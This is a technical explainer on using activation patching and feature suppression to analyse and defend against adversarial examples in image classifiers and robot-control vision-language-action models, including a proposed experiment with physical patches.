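A researcher can separate features such as B and C in the last example with activation patching, which copies a value from one run of the network into another and lets the rest of the computation continue normally.

### Three runs and a ratio

Suppose a network labels a picture of a banana correctly but labels an adversarial version "toaster". A researcher runs the network on the clean picture and stores its activations, then runs it on the adversarial picture and records the logits. The researcher then runs the adversarial picture again, but replaces one component's activation with the stored clean value and lets the later layers compute from it. If the output moves back towards "banana", that component carried part of the error.

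To measure how far the output moves, let $D=z_{\text{true}}-z_{\text{wrong}}$, which is the earlier margin with its sign reversed. It is positive when the network prefers the right answer. The patch effect is

$$\text{patch effect}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{adversarial}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{adversarial}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the clean result. The effect can also fall below 0 or above 1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because a replacement can make the error worse or overshoot the clean result.

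*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends using logit differences instead of probabilities. Suppose $D$, the logit for "banana" minus the logit for the adversarial class, is 10 for the clean picture and −10 for the adversarial one. If replacing a component's activation with its value from the clean picture raises $D$ from −10 to −6, the patch effect is 4/20, or 0.2. If no other class matters, the probability of "banana" rises only from 0.005% to 0.25%, so a measure based on probability would almost miss the component. It would also miss components that work against the right answer, because a probability near zero can hardly fall further.

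A clean picture and its digital adversarial copy are a good pair for activation patching because they differ only in the perturbation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. With a poorly matched pair, it would also pick out components unrelated to the attack.

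### Restoring a clean value or inserting an adversarial one

Copying an activation from the clean run into the adversarial run tests whether undoing one change is enough to correct the error. Researchers can also copy in the other direction to test whether one change is enough to cause the error.

Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can give different results. Suppose an adversarial patch activates two features, and either is enough to make the network answer "toaster". Inserting either feature into the clean run causes the error. But restoring only one leaves the other in place, so the error remains and both features look irrelevant. If the attack needs both features, restoring either one corrects the answer, but inserting only one doesn't change it.

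Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this disagreement between the two directions in language models. For prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions gave almost identical rankings of the attention heads, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For less similar prompts, the correlation was about 0.5 in the small version of GPT-2 and as low as 0.10 in a much larger version. They also proved an upper limit on the disagreement, which rises with the distance between the two runs' activations. An adversarial picture can look the same as the clean one and still produce very different activations in late layers, so a study of attacks should report results for both directions.

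### Restoring single filters in GoogLeNet

In a small student project, *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu (2024) applied the method directly to adversarial examples. They digitally perturbed 256 ImageNet photographs, each towards a random wrong class, which reduced the accuracy of GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1) to zero. They then restored the entire activation map of one convolutional filter at a time, calling each filter a neuron.

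In each photograph, one neuron stood out, with a patch effect about 0.20 higher than the average for all neurons. An effect of 0.2 leaves the wrong class ahead unless the clean logit difference is more than four times the size of the adversarial one, so patching the best single neuron would often not correct the answer. Rathi and Yu also tested whether the largest effect was significantly above zero, but this is a weak test because the largest of thousands of values would almost always be positive.

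The 256 photographs had 184 different best neurons. Rathi and Yu found 54 when they attacked a single photograph with 256 different target classes, and 87 when they attacked 256 photographs with one target class. They conclude that GoogLeNet has no universal "adversarial" neuron and that the relevant neuron depends on both the photograph and the target. This fits *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), which found that successful attacks raise activations important to the wrong class and lower those important to the true class.

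Small circuits did only slightly better. Most contained two or three neurons, the mean effect was 0.26, and the circuits also differed between photographs.

Of the 256 best neurons, 254 were in layer 32 or later, and Rathi and Yu infer that these attacks exploit neurons in late layers. But the method favours late layers. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the clean value of a late component already includes the results of every clean computation before it. If an attack slightly changes hundreds of early neurons, restoring any one of them has little effect, even though the error begins in those neurons.

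In a final experiment, Rathi and Yu changed the pixels of each adversarial picture until its best neuron was close to its clean activation. GoogLeNet then classified 21.86% of the pictures correctly. This result does not isolate the neuron's role, since the new pixels also changed other activations and might have disrupted a fragile perturbation regardless of the neuron's activation.

### Changing many components at once

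Evidence from vision transformers suggests that early layers matter more than the GoogLeNet results imply. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that were among the most important for an attacked picture but not for its clean version. They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying its activation by its gradient, then reduced the selected neurons' activations to a tenth of their value.

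Reducing the activations of selected neurons raised ViT-B's accuracy against a 100-step digital attack from 11.7% to 71.3%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 88.0% to 85.7%. Reducing activations in the first layer alone worked well, but reducing them only in the last few layers left accuracy near zero. When the neurons were selected using ten classes, reducing their activations also raised accuracy on a different set of 100 classes, to 60.0%.

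These results do not necessarily contradict those from GoogLeNet, because the networks and the interventions differ. Activation patching replaces an activation with its clean value, so it can restore evidence for the true class in a late layer. Reducing an activation only weakens what the attack added, which may not be enough once the evidence for the true class is gone. Islam and colleagues also changed many neurons at once, so they could detect an effect spread across an early layer.

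However, they do not report reducing the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison. This comparison matters because almost any change to the first layer might disrupt a finely tuned digital perturbation. They also do not say whether the attacker optimised the pictures against the defended network, which is a much harder test for a defence.

Żukowska and colleagues provide the most thorough recent tests of this kind in vision models. They traced circuits for ordinary classes as well as for misleading text. For the ordinary classes, they paired each photograph with a copy in which software had replaced the object with background. In ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the chosen class. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for "revolver" overlapped most with those for "rifle" and "assault rifle". The printed turtle's labels moved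 among the same classes, perhaps because their circuits overlap, though nobody has traced a circuit for the turtle.

### Suppressing a feature in robot-control models

Horiba and colleagues tested an intervention that works without a clean copy of the image. They studied two models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, which use camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm. For each model, they optimised one patch to push the robot's movements away from the correct ones, and added it to the camera images in a simulator.

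They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from runs without a patch. In ten further runs, they switched the patch on and off, and chose the feature whose correlation with the patch's presence exceeded 0.6 in the most runs. They also trained a linear probe to detect the patch from the model's activations. When the probe detects a patch, the defence subtracts part of the feature:

$$h'=h-g\,\lambda\,z\,d .$$

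Here $z$ is the feature's strength and $d$ is its direction. The gate $g$ is 1 when the probe detects a patch and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the feature to remove. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best, and removing more made the results worse.

The table shows how often π0.5 completed its task. In the intermittent attacks, each appearance of the patch lasted ten frames.

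| Patch | No suppression | Suppression when detected | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| 3 appearances | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| 10 appearances | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| Always visible | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

When the patch appeared ten times, suppression recovered 6.4 of the 28.4 percentage points lost to the patch. Each figure for the intermittent attacks comes from 500 runs, so chance could produce a difference of about 5.6 points if the runs were independent. The 6.4-point gain is therefore probably real, but the 2.4-point gain with three appearances could easily be chance. SmolVLA gained only 1.0 and 1.4 points, and its success rate without a patch fell from 41.4% to 36.6%.

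Constantly suppressing the feature did great damage even without an attack, so the feature, or something that overlaps with it, also matters for ordinary control. Suppressing it only when necessary avoids much of this damage. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses a similar approach against misleading text, changing only attention heads that are more active than they usually are on clean images.

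The last row is the most relevant to physical attacks, because a printed patch usually stays in view. In that row, suppressing the feature lowered success even though the patch was always present. The feature may respond to the patch without causing most of the damage, or the harm from constant suppression may cancel any benefit.

Horiba and colleagues also suppressed randomly selected features for comparison. Suppressing some of these helped, though less than suppressing the chosen feature, so the benefit was only partly specific to that feature. The probe flagged every patch of random noise but few plain white or black ones, so it is not specific to adversarial patches and may respond largely to dense texture.

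An ordinary picture of a robot gripper reduced success more than the optimised patch did. When the picture appeared ten times, π0.5's success fell to 4.4%, and suppression raised it to 33.6%. The gripper picture would be a good candidate for a physical test, since nobody optimised its pixels. However, Horiba and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, with one optimised patch per model.

### A test with matched photographs

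No published study appears to have patched activations between matched photographs of a physical attack. Removing attention heads from CLIP protected it against handwritten notes in photographs, and so did suppressing the features that Joseph and colleagues identified. However, neither method was tested on the same note across controlled angles and light levels.

Bagley and colleagues used part of the necessary equipment, a screen that could swap an adversarial patch for random noise or a blank image without changing the angle, distance or light. They recorded only the detector's output, but a researcher with access to the network could store its activations for the same photographs.

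For each combination of angle and light level, the researcher would photograph an object with no patch, with a harmless control patch and with the adversarial patch. The camera's exposure should stay fixed, because a bright patch can make an automatic camera darken the whole picture. The researcher would then restore one feature at a time in the adversarial run and calculate a patch effect for each condition. In this invented example, the first three columns of numbers are logit differences between the true and target classes:

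| Angle | Clean | Adversarial | Feature restored | Patch effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8 | −4 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 45° | 6 | −1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 60° | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.50 |

In head-on views, restoring the feature undoes three quarters of the attack's effect. At 45 degrees, it undoes only a seventh, so the feature no longer explains the error. Restoring it still brings the two classes' scores level, but only because the wrong class was only slightly ahead. Counting corrected answers could therefore make the feature look more important than it is.

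At 60 degrees the attack has already failed, and the patch effect is unreliable because its denominator is only 1. An error of 0.5 in the patched result would move the effect to 0 or 1. A study should therefore report the logit differences as well as the ratio.

To find out why the attack fails at 60 degrees, the researcher could take the feature's value from the head-on adversarial run and insert it into the 60-degree run. If the network then classifies the image as "toaster", losing that feature plausibly caused the failure. If it does not, the attack must depend on something else, or the object's own features may be too strong at that angle.

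If the adversarial pattern itself causes the error, restoring activations from a control photograph with a non-adversarial patch should correct it about as well as restoring them from the clean photograph. A blank patch controls for the hidden area, and a patch of random noise also controls for dense contrast. A third control, made by rearranging blocks of the adversarial patch, would keep the same colours.

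The photographs should cover angles and light levels at which the attack works and others at which it fails. For example, the printed patch that Schack and colleagues tested tolerated dimmer light but failed when the image became overexposed, so a study of that patch should include more bright conditions than dim ones. The researcher should also choose features using one set of photographs and test them on another, because the largest effect among thousands of features may otherwise be due to chance.

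If the features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researcher should first check that the attack still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, as Stevinson and colleagues did for CLIP.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that patching needs a separate run for every component, so an exhaustive search of a large model takes a lot of compute. The number of runs is manageable if the list of features is short. Testing 50 features under 75 conditions would take 3,750 patched runs for each object and each direction of copying.

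### Photographs that do not line up

A digital perturbation leaves every object in the same place, but objects rarely line up exactly across two photographs. If the camera moves between them, copying an activation map from the first photograph to the second can put evidence for the banana where the second shows the table. A low patch effect might then be due only to this misalignment.

Displaying the patches on a screen in front of a fixed camera would prevent most misalignment between photographs taken under the same condition. With printed patches, software can align the photographs before they enter the network, although resampling the pixels slightly changes the picture. Comparing different angles is harder, because alignment cannot match surfaces that appear in only one of the photographs. Averaging a feature over all positions removes the need for alignment but discards information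 that later layers may use.

Biton and colleagues repeatedly photographed an untouched scene and found that even perfectly aligned photographs differ. Copying activations between two clean photographs of the same scene would show how much of a measured effect comes from such differences. The effect of restoring a feature in the adversarial run should be clearly larger than this baseline.

### Activations that no photograph produces

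A copied value can be normal on its own but form an unnatural combination with the activations around it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two units whose natural values fill a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, one input might give the values (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Copying the first unit's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre.

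Some of these unnatural combinations are harmless because later layers don't respond to the difference. Others activate pathways that ordinary inputs don't, and can produce the result the researcher expected. Restoring the "toaster" feature might then correct the answer through a pathway that didn't contribute to the original error.

With an adversarial patch, it is harder to tell whether restoring a feature has produced unnatural activations, because the patch may already have made them unusual. A researcher could compare the activations after restoration with those from many clean and adversarial photographs, and treat the result with caution if they differ greatly from both. The researcher could also restore the feature in small steps. If the model's prediction becomes correct only at the most unnatural values, the result is weak evidence about the attack.

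Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, also controlled for the size of the change. They replaced one block's output with its average, which changes each channel by some amount. They compared this with a change of the same size in the same place, but shuffled among the channels. In MambaVision, which combines attention with another way of passing information between positions, the two changes lowered accuracy almost equally. In the transformer DeiT-Small, the unshuffled change lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one.

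The same control would work for an attack. The researcher would shuffle the correction among the channels before adding it to the adversarial run. If the shuffled correction restores the right answer about as well as the real one, the result provides little evidence about the feature.

### Backup pathways

A network may also compensate for a researcher's change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models, where removing one attention layer causes another to increase its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda report that this compensation replaces about 70% of what the original component contributed, so the component looks less important than it is.

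Backup components can be hard to detect until the main components are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in the small version of GPT-2. Ranking heads by their importance in the intact model placed a backup head above an ordinary one 60% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after three main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

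Vision models show signs of similar redundancy. In MambaVision, removing all blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each block separately. Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits built for the same class from different samples of photographs shared only some of their connections, which they interpret as redundancy. Both findings are reasons to test features in groups, though neither concerns a physical attack.

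At 45 degrees in the invented example, restoring the feature might have little effect because a second feature can sustain the error alone. If restoring the second feature alone also gives a low patch effect, but restoring both gives 0.9, then either feature can sustain the error without the other, and restoring one at a time does not reveal their roles. Testing every pair among 50 features would take 1,225 runs per photograph. Pairing only the strongest feature with each of the others would take just 49 more runs, but would miss pairs that do not include it.
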